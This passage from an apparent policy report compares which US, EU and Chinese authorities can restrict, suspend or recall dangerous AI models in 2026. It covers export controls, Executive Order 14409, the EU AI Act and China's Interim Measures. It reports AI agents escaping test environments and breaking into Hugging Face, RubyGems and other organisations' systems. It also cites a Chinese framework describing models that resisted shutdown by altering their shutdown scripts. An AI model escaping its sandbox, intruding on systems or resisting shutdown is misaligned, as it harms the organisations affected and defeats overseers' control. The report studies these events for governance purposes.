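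The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under it in the federal appeals court in Washington, and Anthropic did so on 9 March (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). This time the court sided with the government, upholding the exclusion on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Two of the three judges found "ample support" for the department's view that having Claude inside its own systems was a security risk. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has since asked the court to reconsider.

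Even a designation that survives in court does much less than a halt order would. In the California case, government lawyers accepted that military contractors could still use Claude for their other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The Pentagon can deprive a developer of an important customer, but everyone else can keep using the model. The statutes also concern risks to the government's own systems, so they would be a poor fit for a jailbreak that endangered hospitals.

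### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order calls for a classified process to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

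Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered. The government gets access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before a wider release.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to design this arrangement, in consultation with White House officials and the Commerce Department. Lawfare points out that it moved the reviews to the security establishment and away from the civilian standards office, whose unit CAISI had tested frontier models until then. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* reports that an earlier draft set a longer access period of 90 days, and that the administration considered mandatory reviews before dropping the idea.

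The order gives none of these agencies a veto, and section 3(c) disclaims mandatory licensing. Just Security notes that the order could not lawfully have created a licensing system anyway, because it invokes no statute that would allow one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

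Section 3(c) protects developers less than it may appear to. It limits only what the section itself authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the June export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order. That is a fair political criticism, but the order's text left Commerce free to use export law.

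### How voluntary review became a release gate

OpenAI said it had limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners on 26 June at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". According to the Center for American Progress, the administration approved a broad launch by 8 July. Officials had delayed the general release of a frontier model for about 12 days without issuing an order, and the public doesn't know what they were checking.

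The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute both say the result amounts to licensing. Cato generally opposes pre-approval of AI, but argues that the informal version may be worse than a formal one because it has no published standard, no written reasons and no appeal. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, as calling the system "almost vibes-based".

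Cato goes further and says companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. The evidence for that is thin, because no developer is known to have refused outright. Anthropic says it worked with officials on testing Fable 5, and Commerce stopped the model anyway, so taking part did not protect it. OpenAI's decision shows that a request can be enough when the government has recently used export controls against a competitor, although the company may also have wanted good relations with officials for other reasons.

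The administration finished the framework at the start of August and went over it with major AI companies at the White House on 4 August. It does not apply to open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The reviews still had no single lead. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were leading the work together, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

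The White House has not published the framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some questions outsiders still could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, saying that disclosure could gravely damage national security. It had to provide an index, however, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI labs naming partners the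 government had cleared for early access to a model. The first message is dated 25 June, the day before GPT-5.6's limited release, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before the framework was ready.

The only record the government pointed to on legal authority was a draft executive order from 24 May that includes discussion with Justice Department lawyers. That discussion may mention a statute, but the order Trump signed does not. The framework therefore lets officials ask for a delay before release. If a model proves dangerous after release, they must rely on export controls and the other borrowed laws.

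### What California and New York can do

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill became law, lists no power to suspend a model. It also records that legislators had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits.

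A California emergency official could therefore learn of a deadly threat within a day but have no power under the Act to order the developer to do anything. The state's Attorney General can sue for penalties and could also ask a court for an injunction under California's general unfair-competition law. But an injunction would require showing unlawful conduct, such as a false statement about safety, and the developer of a dangerous model may not have broken any law.

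New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the Act, like SB 53, includes no power to interrupt a model. Congress may also weaken the states' existing powers. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

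### The existing powers compared

| Agency | Legal hook | Fastest action | Main gap for a US-made model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce (export controls) | Export Administration Regulations | An "is informed" letter, effective immediately | Remote use may not be an export; published weights are generally exempt |
| Commerce (supply-chain rules) | 15 C.F.R. Part 791, under IEEPA | A ban on dealings with a foreign-adversary supplier, usually after months | Ordinary American suppliers are outside the rules |
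| Treasury | IEEPA | Sanctions within a day, once the President has declared an emergency | Needs a foreign threat and a foreign interest; exempts informational materials |
| President | Defense Production Act | An order to put other work first or reallocate resources | Designed to direct production; officials must check which parts are in force |
| President | Communications Act, section 606(c) | An emergency shutdown of devices | May not cover servers; courts would probably resist |
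| Homeland Security, through CISA | 44 U.S.C. 3553 | An emergency directive to civilian agencies, within days | Does not bind developers or private users |
| FTC | FTC Act, section 5 | A court order, possibly within days | Needs an unfair or deceptive practice |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Consumer Product Safety Act | A court case over an imminent hazard | Standalone software may not be an "article" |
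| FCC | Communications Act | Measures against carriers or equipment | A hosted model is neither |
| Pentagon | 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the 2018 supply-chain act | Removal from its own systems; up to 180 days for Claude | Other customers keep the model |
| White House, Treasury, NSA and CISA | Executive Order 14409 | A request to delay or limit a release | Voluntary, with no power to withdraw a released model |
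| California Emergency Services and Attorney General | SB 53 | Receiving a report, then suing for penalties | No power to suspend a model |
| New York Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Receiving a report within 72 hours, then seeking penalties | No power to suspend a model |

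## Checking who can act in the European Union

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a law, the AI Act, that gives named authorities power over dangerous AI. The Act applies directly in all 27 member states and divides that power between the European Commission and national bodies. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

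### Models and systems

The Act distinguishes between a model and a product built on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75* reproduces the definition of a general-purpose model, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into other products. An AI system works out from its input how to produce outputs such as content, predictions or decisions. A model becomes part of a system when a company adds a user interface and other components. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is therefore a model, and ChatGPT is a system.

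The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes enforcement as partly centralised and partly national. The Commission alone enforces the rules for models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules for systems.

The strictest model rules apply to providers (the companies that develop models and put them on the market) whose models have "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, one tenth of the threshold in America's FRONTIER Act. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

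Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, including American companies. The trade news site PPC Land reports that full enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models that were on sale before August 2025.

### From an information request to a recall

The Commission normally starts by asking for documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it must give the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline, but it doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing such a request or giving misleading answers is "finable on its own".

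The AI Office can then evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows this if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

The European Commission can demand far more access than American testers get under their voluntary framework. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets it demand access to the weights and the servers that host the model, as well as every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests.

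The Act has no time limit for an evaluation, and the Commission sets the deadline for access case by case. Before August, the Commission could not compel access. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Unlike Anthropic in June, the company would know what it had to do to keep its model on the market.

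The last step is the request under Article 93, which the Commission can make where it is "necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, to reduce a risk, or to meet its documentation and similar duties. In the European Commission's text, only the request to reduce a risk has its own standard of proof, which is that an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The article sets no separate standard for a recall, the most severe measure, and does not require an evaluation. A court would still apply the EU's general principle of proportionality and ask whether a milder measure would have worked. Until a court has done so, officials and companies cannot know how much evidence a recall needs.

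If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it. The Commission must first send preliminary findings, give the provider at least 21 days to answer in writing and let it see the case file if it asks. The Commission must impose the fine within five years of the conduct. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. Article 101, which governs these fines, provides for no daily penalty. A provider that expected to earn more than the fine could therefore leave its model on sale during the case.

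### Urgent measures and appeals

The Commission can also act in an emergency, under the implementing regulation rather than the AI Act itself. Before opening proceedings for a fine, it can order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a "prima facie finding" that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence at first sight points that way. This power is the EU's nearest equivalent to the FRONTIER Act's provisional order.

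The Commission must be able to name a suspected breach, not just show that a model is dangerous. This should rarely be an obstacle with frontier models, because their providers have a broad duty to reduce systemic risks. A bigger weakness is that the regulation sets no maximum duration for an interim measure and no conditions for lifting it.

A provider could also challenge the power itself. The Commission based the regulation on two articles of the AI Act that let it set the details of evaluations and fine proceedings, and neither mentions interim measures. Parliament and the member states explicitly gave the Commission such a power over online platforms in the Digital Services Act. A provider would probably argue that the Commission has given itself a power that legislators withheld. The Commission could reply that it can already seek a model's withdrawal under Article 93, and that urgent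 measures are a normal part of such proceedings. No court has ruled on the question.

The Commission must ordinarily give a provider at least ten working days to respond before adopting a measure against it. In urgent cases the Commission may act first and hear the provider afterwards. The provider can then ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months, and can appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The decision stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it. It is less clear whether a provider can challenge an Article 93 "request", but EU courts look at an act's legal effects more than its name, and such a request exposes the provider to a fine.

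### How a national authority stops an AI system

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, are responsible for most AI systems. *Article 74* of the AI Act extends Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, to AI systems, which gives these authorities much the same powers they have over other products. They can demand documents, inspect premises and order a system withdrawn. If nothing else will remove a serious risk, they can have access to a website restricted.

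The usual procedure, set out in Article 79, begins when an authority has good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the three risks named in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*. The authority checks whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system, usually within no more than 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can provisionally ban or withdraw the system in its own country. It must then notify the other authorities, according to the European Commission's *Article 79*.

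Those other countries and the Commission have three months to object. If none does, the measure counts as justified, and every other national authority must take similar steps without undue delay. If any of them objects, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide whether the measure was justified. For practices that the Act bans outright, the periods are 30 and 60 days. A dangerous chatbot taken off the market in Spain could therefore stay on sale in Portugal for months, unless the Portuguese authority acted sooner on its own.

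Article 79 may not cover an ordinary chatbot. A recital to the AI Act, reproduced on the documentation site Springlex, applies the article's procedure to prohibited systems, high-risk systems (those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or policing, or in regulated products) and dangerous systems that break the transparency rules. A chatbot that gives lethal advice but clearly identifies itself as a machine might be none of these. Regulation 2019/1020 separately requires authorities to withdraw products that present a serious risk. An authority could try to rely on that regulation, but the company would probably argue that the AI Act's narrower procedure takes priority.

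### Who has the job in five countries

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed the deadline.

| Country | Main authority for AI systems | Its other work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur | Regulates telecoms, post, energy and rail networks | The cabinet approved the necessary bill in February 2026, six months late |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Protects networks and critical infrastructure | A law of September 2025 gave it the job |
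| Ireland | Some 15 existing regulators | Includes consumer protection, telecoms, finance, medicines and data protection | Named by September 2025; the government then planned a central AI office to coordinate them |
| Spain | AESIA, the AI supervision agency | None; the government created it for AI | Operating since 2024, but its full enforcement role depended on a law that was still a draft at the deadline |
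| Austria | None confirmed by April 2026 | The telecom and broadcasting regulator runs an AI advice desk | Late |

Germany's choice, the Bundesnetzagentur, has the practical advantage of already taking unsafe or unlawful radio equipment off the market. Italy's cybersecurity agency is better placed to understand a jailbreak that helps hackers. But it answers to the prime minister's office, and critics have questioned whether it is independent enough to meet the Act's requirement that authorities work impartially. Italy's privacy regulator has also acted against chatbots under data-protection law.

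In Ireland, the responsible regulator depends on what a system is used for. A consumer body might deal with one chatbot and the central bank with another, even if both run on the same model. This brings in people who know each industry, but someone reporting an urgent danger must first work out whom to tell. None of these national arrangements affects the Commission's power over models.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

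The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved many of the best-known chatbots from national authorities to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text. The AI Office now has sole charge of systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude app, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A chatbot that a travel agency builds on Claude generally stays with a national authority. National authorities also keep some systems that developers build on their own models, including those for critical infrastructure, law enforcement, courts and regulated products such as medical devices.

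The AI Office has stronger powers over these systems than over the models inside them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, it has all the powers of a market surveillance authority, so it can order a company to withdraw a system. It can also impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company disobeys. If Fable 5 became dangerous, the AI Office could order Anthropic to take the Claude app off the EU market. But the Omnibus didn't change Article 93, so outside an emergency the Office could only request that Anthropic stop supplying the model to other companies.

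The AI Office must notify a country's authority before taking a system off that country's market. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to step in, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Four months is too long if a chatbot is hurting people, although the Office can reply sooner.

The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those rules apply, authorities have fewer grounds for withdrawing a system. They gained one on 2 December 2026, when the Act's new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, took effect.

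### When a chatbot and its model are both dangerous

Suppose Tarn, the invented developer from the earlier example, sells Heron 2 in the EU, both through its own chatbot and to other firms. One of these firms, a German company called Velm, uses Heron 2 to run a companion chatbot for teenagers. Velm's chatbot encourages several users to harm themselves, and it never tells them they are talking to a machine. Tests then show that Heron 2 behaves the same way without Velm's software.

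The Bundesnetzagentur handles Velm. Hiding that a chatbot is a machine breaks the transparency rules, so the authority can use Article 79 and ban the chatbot in Germany if Velm doesn't fix or withdraw it in time. The authority has no power over the Heron 2 model. Only the AI Office can evaluate the model, and only the Commission can ask Tarn to withdraw it. The AI Office also handles Tarn's own chatbot, because Tarn makes both the chatbot and the model.

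The two authorities could reach different results without either making a mistake. The AI Office might decide that the harm is serious but not a systemic risk, and the Commission might accept Tarn's promise to retrain the model by spring. Velm's chatbot would then be banned in Germany while Tarn's, with the same fault, stayed on sale there. The Bundesnetzagentur could ask the AI Office to act against Tarn's chatbot but could not ban it.

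Persuading Tarn to withdraw Heron 2 from the EU would also cause trouble, because every product built on the model would lose it, including products that national authorities had checked and found safe. The AI Office must warn national authorities before it removes a system from their markets, but Article 93 requires no such warning for a model. A hospital could lose a tool its regulator had approved, and the regulator might not find out until the hospital reported it.

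### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's powers face their first real test after AI agents escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three organisations. On 31 July, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were talking to both companies.

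*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes an earlier incident in May, when OpenAI models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for programmers. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit the report the AI Act requires.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal information requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

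On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So four months after its powers took effect, the Commission was still at the first step in this case. Google has disclosed a similar incident, in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test, but the reported plans do not include Google.

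Opening formal proceedings would lead towards a fine but would not stop a model. The Commission can evaluate a model or request its withdrawal without opening them. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but must get the political backing, money and expertise to use them. Political backing could be the hardest of these to secure. The Next Web reports that Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

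### Does the research exemption cover an escaped model?

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Act did not apply to the tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before release. Constantin cites lawyers who conclude that the Act therefore does not cover the tests. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Gori points out that the Act is product legislation, based on placing something on the market, and that an unreleased model does not fit it easily.

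The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must control systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Article 55 supports this by requiring providers to address risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Andrš (2026) similarly argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act can cover models a company never releases to the public.

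Article 2 also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose. The agent was loose on the internet, but breaking into Hugging Face was not its intended purpose, so the Commission probably can't rely on this clause.

The answer may depend on which models escaped. The definition excludes models only before they are placed on the market, so a company testing a model it already sold could not rely on it. For a model that had never been on sale, the companies have the better reading of the definition. They could also read Article 55 to mean that a provider must answer for risks in development only once it releases the model. On that reading, the Commission could examine a failed test only after the release, which would be too late to prevent an escape.

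Even if the Commission wins this argument, it may not be able to stop a test, because a company cannot withdraw a model that it never put on the market. But after an evaluation, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that these might include restricting internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Pandit also warned that a provider can shut down one model and say it is now using another. Restricting how the company runs its tests would therefore do more about escapes during testing than recalling a single model.

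## Checking who can act in China

China has no general AI law like the EU's, but since August 2023 its regulators have been able to order a company to suspend a public AI service. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervises online content, personal data and network security. It shares the work with several other bodies. Most of the enforcement actions these regulators have announced concern harmful content, missing labels or missing paperwork.

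### Five regulators and the Party

The CAC and six other government bodies jointly issued the Interim Measures for generative AI in 2023. In AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), Article 16 requires each department to supervise AI services according to its own duties but does not specify which should act first. In April 2026, five bodies issued a second set of rules, for chatbots that imitate people. Article 4 of those rules puts the CAC in charge of coordination, according to a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

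| Body | Main role in AI | What it could do in a halt |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Coordinates the rules for AI services and receives filings and security assessments | Order a suspension, have apps removed, start the blocking of a foreign service |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Regulates telecoms and writes industry standards, including those for robots | Order a suspension, act against the networks and telecom licences a service depends on |
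| Ministry of Public Security | Polices computer crime | Order a suspension, open a criminal investigation |
| State Administration for Market Regulation | Oversees products, advertising and technical standards | Recall a physical product with AI inside, punish false claims |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy and promotes the use of AI | Summon a company's head; it has no obvious tool of its own for stopping a service |

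The CAC, MIIT and the police can all order a suspension under the 2026 rules, and a single danger could concern all three. If a chatbot helped criminals break into hospital networks, the CAC could treat its answers as illegal content, MIIT could treat the case as a network-security problem, and the police could investigate a crime. The planning commission has a different problem, because it also promotes the technology it supervises. In November it announced plans to spread AI through mining, disaster relief and manufacturing, according to Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026).

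The Communist Party can settle disputes between these bodies. The CAC and the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission are one organisation with two names, so a ministry that disagrees with the CAC is also disagreeing with a Party office. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* lists that Party office as one of the law's two principal drafters. Article 3 of the law, in a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, places cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership.

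### From correction to suspension

Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, officials can inspect an AI service and require its provider to explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help. If they find a violation, Article 21 requires them to first apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes, some of which allow the authorities to close a website or revoke a licence. If no statute applies, the responsible department can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or set a deadline for correction. It can order the provider to suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the correction or, without waiting for one, if the circumstances are serious.

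PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the final text dropped the fines and permanent termination of a service that were in an earlier draft. But the final text sets no maximum length for a suspension and no conditions for ending one, so a suspended company might wait indefinitely.

Under Article 20, when a foreign service breaks Chinese law, the CAC notifies other authorities, which take "technical measures", in practice blocking the service. Blocking it does not stop foreign users from using the model to attack China, a danger State Security Minister Chen Yixin described in September. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports his warning that American models such as Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

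### Filing as a gate

Chinese regulators also control which models reach the public. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover most public chatbots. Developers of large models make a further filing for the model. The provincial cyberspace office examines the documents and test results, and the CAC in Beijing then reviews them. A filing is nominally a notification, but it works much like a licence because a developer cannot lawfully launch without completing it.

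The tests are mainly about content. In its 2024 guidance, the national cybersecurity standards committee told developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and make sure at least 90% of sampled answers were acceptable. The listed risks include subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass and still be very good at finding flaws in software.

Withdrawing a filing is of limited use against a dangerous model. The Interim Measures borrow their filing procedure from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes as the start of China's AI rulebook. Under the 2022 rules, a provider cancels its own filing when it closes a service. Officials revoke a filing if the company obtained it with false information, and cancel one after the authorities have shut the company's site or taken away its licence. The rules do not list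 a newly discovered danger as a ground for revocation, so officials would have to use a suspension order.

A missing filing still has consequences, because other companies check for it. Huawei has added a review of AI filings to its app store. Such checks are compulsory for human-like chatbots. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), app stores must verify a service's assessments and filings before listing it. If a service breaks the rules, the store must refuse it, attach a warning, suspend it or remove it. That gives the CAC a way to stop new downloads without the developer's help.

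### The 2026 rules for human-like AI

The 2026 rules, which took effect on 15 July, cover services that imitate a person's character to provide ongoing emotional interaction, such as virtual partners. They exclude customer-service bots and work assistants. A provider must assess a service's safety before launch, again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and whenever it may endanger national security. A provincial cyberspace office can also demand an assessment at any time.

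Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a major safety risk to limit the service's functions or stop offering it, without waiting for an order. If officials find the risk first, they can summon the provider's legal representative and require changes. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a suspension order and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 (about $28,000) if someone's life or health was harmed. Fines of that size would matter little to a large developer, which would lose far more from a suspension.

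Some of the largest companies closed features before the rules applied. According to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026), Alibaba set 10 July as the date for switching off Qwen's human-like agents and the agents its users had built, and 15 July for the rest. ByteDance also chose 15 July for Doubao, and Tencent had removed a similar feature in June. The companies had three months' notice of the rules, and there was no public order to close the features. Doubao cited "product adjustment". In *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), an industry observer said that Alibaba and ByteDance may also have wanted to spend less on features that earned little. The timing suggests that the rules influenced the closures, but it does not show by how much.

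Chinese regulators issued guidelines for AI agents in May. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. Those improvements should make it easier to carry out an order to halt an agent.

### Cybersecurity law and emergencies

Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. The changes include higher fines, wider reach over conduct abroad and a new Article 20 on AI, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the change as part of a move towards regulating AI sector by sector. Article 20, quoted in 金's *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026), commits the state to supporting AI research and computing power and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it creates no new power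 to stop a model.

China requires faster incident reporting than California or New York. CAC rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a major cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. A break-in by an escaped agent would probably qualify because it harms somebody's systems, but a worrying test result would not.

The State Council, China's cabinet, included AI safety in its revised national emergency plan in February 2025. Under the plan, officials are supposed to prepare for such risks, but a regulator would still need one of the powers above to give a developer an order. In an extreme case, the Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area with the State Council's approval. Like an American shutdown of servers under the Communications Act, that would disrupt much more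 than the model.

### What regulators have stopped

In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began a national campaign against abuses of AI. By early July local cyberspace offices had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The grounds were missing model filings, weak filtering, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. Beijing's office took down a batch of apps. The total does not distinguish removals from milder measures such as orders to correct, so far fewer services may have gone offline.

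The second phase had reached more than 2,400 websites and apps by 2 September. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) lists the phase's targets as false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. The largest developers got gentler treatment. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) reports that the CAC pressed the developers of Doubao, Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao and Baidu's Ernie to check their own models and block more content harmful to minors. All four models kept running. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) adds that the CAC sanctioned two other apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, over labelling.

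The CAC's announcements give totals and examples, but not how long each case took. An older case outside AI shows how fast the agency can act. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC opened a security review and stopped Didi from registering new users, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the app. People who already had the app could keep using it. New registrations resumed only in January 2023, after Didi paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan.

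### Dangerous content and dangerous capability

None of the AI cases above involved officials stopping a model because of its capabilities, such as running a cyberattack or helping to make a weapon. No Chinese order to halt a model for that reason appears to be public. In August 2026, Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, and The Straits Times' report mentions no Chinese order in response.

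Content rules can apply to some dangerous abilities. Suppose Tarn offered Heron 2 in China and the model wrote code for a user to attack a hospital. If that code was illegal content, Article 14 of the Interim Measures would require Tarn to stop the model from producing it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. If Tarn refused, the CAC could order a suspension.

The law is much weaker before a model is released. Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did, the police could investigate the break-in, but the CAC could not use the Interim Measures to stop the testing. The European Commission faces a similar argument about its research exemption, but it can at least cite a text about risks from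 development.

Another gap is that taking an open-weight model down from Chinese sites would not remove copies already abroad. Officials removed nine open-source datasets in the spring campaign, so they can evidently make Chinese sites take down files, presumably including a model's weights.

Chinese officials take these dangers seriously. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the national standards committee wrote under the CAC's guidance, describes models that were ordered to shut down but kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script. It also covers the risks of open models and calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. But the framework is guidance and carries no penalties.

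Binding rules may follow. In November the planning commission announced plans for laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and for safety standards covering development through deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). The commission did not publish a text or give a date. If the laws cover models still in development, they could close the gap that exists before release.

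### Speed, overlap and the courts

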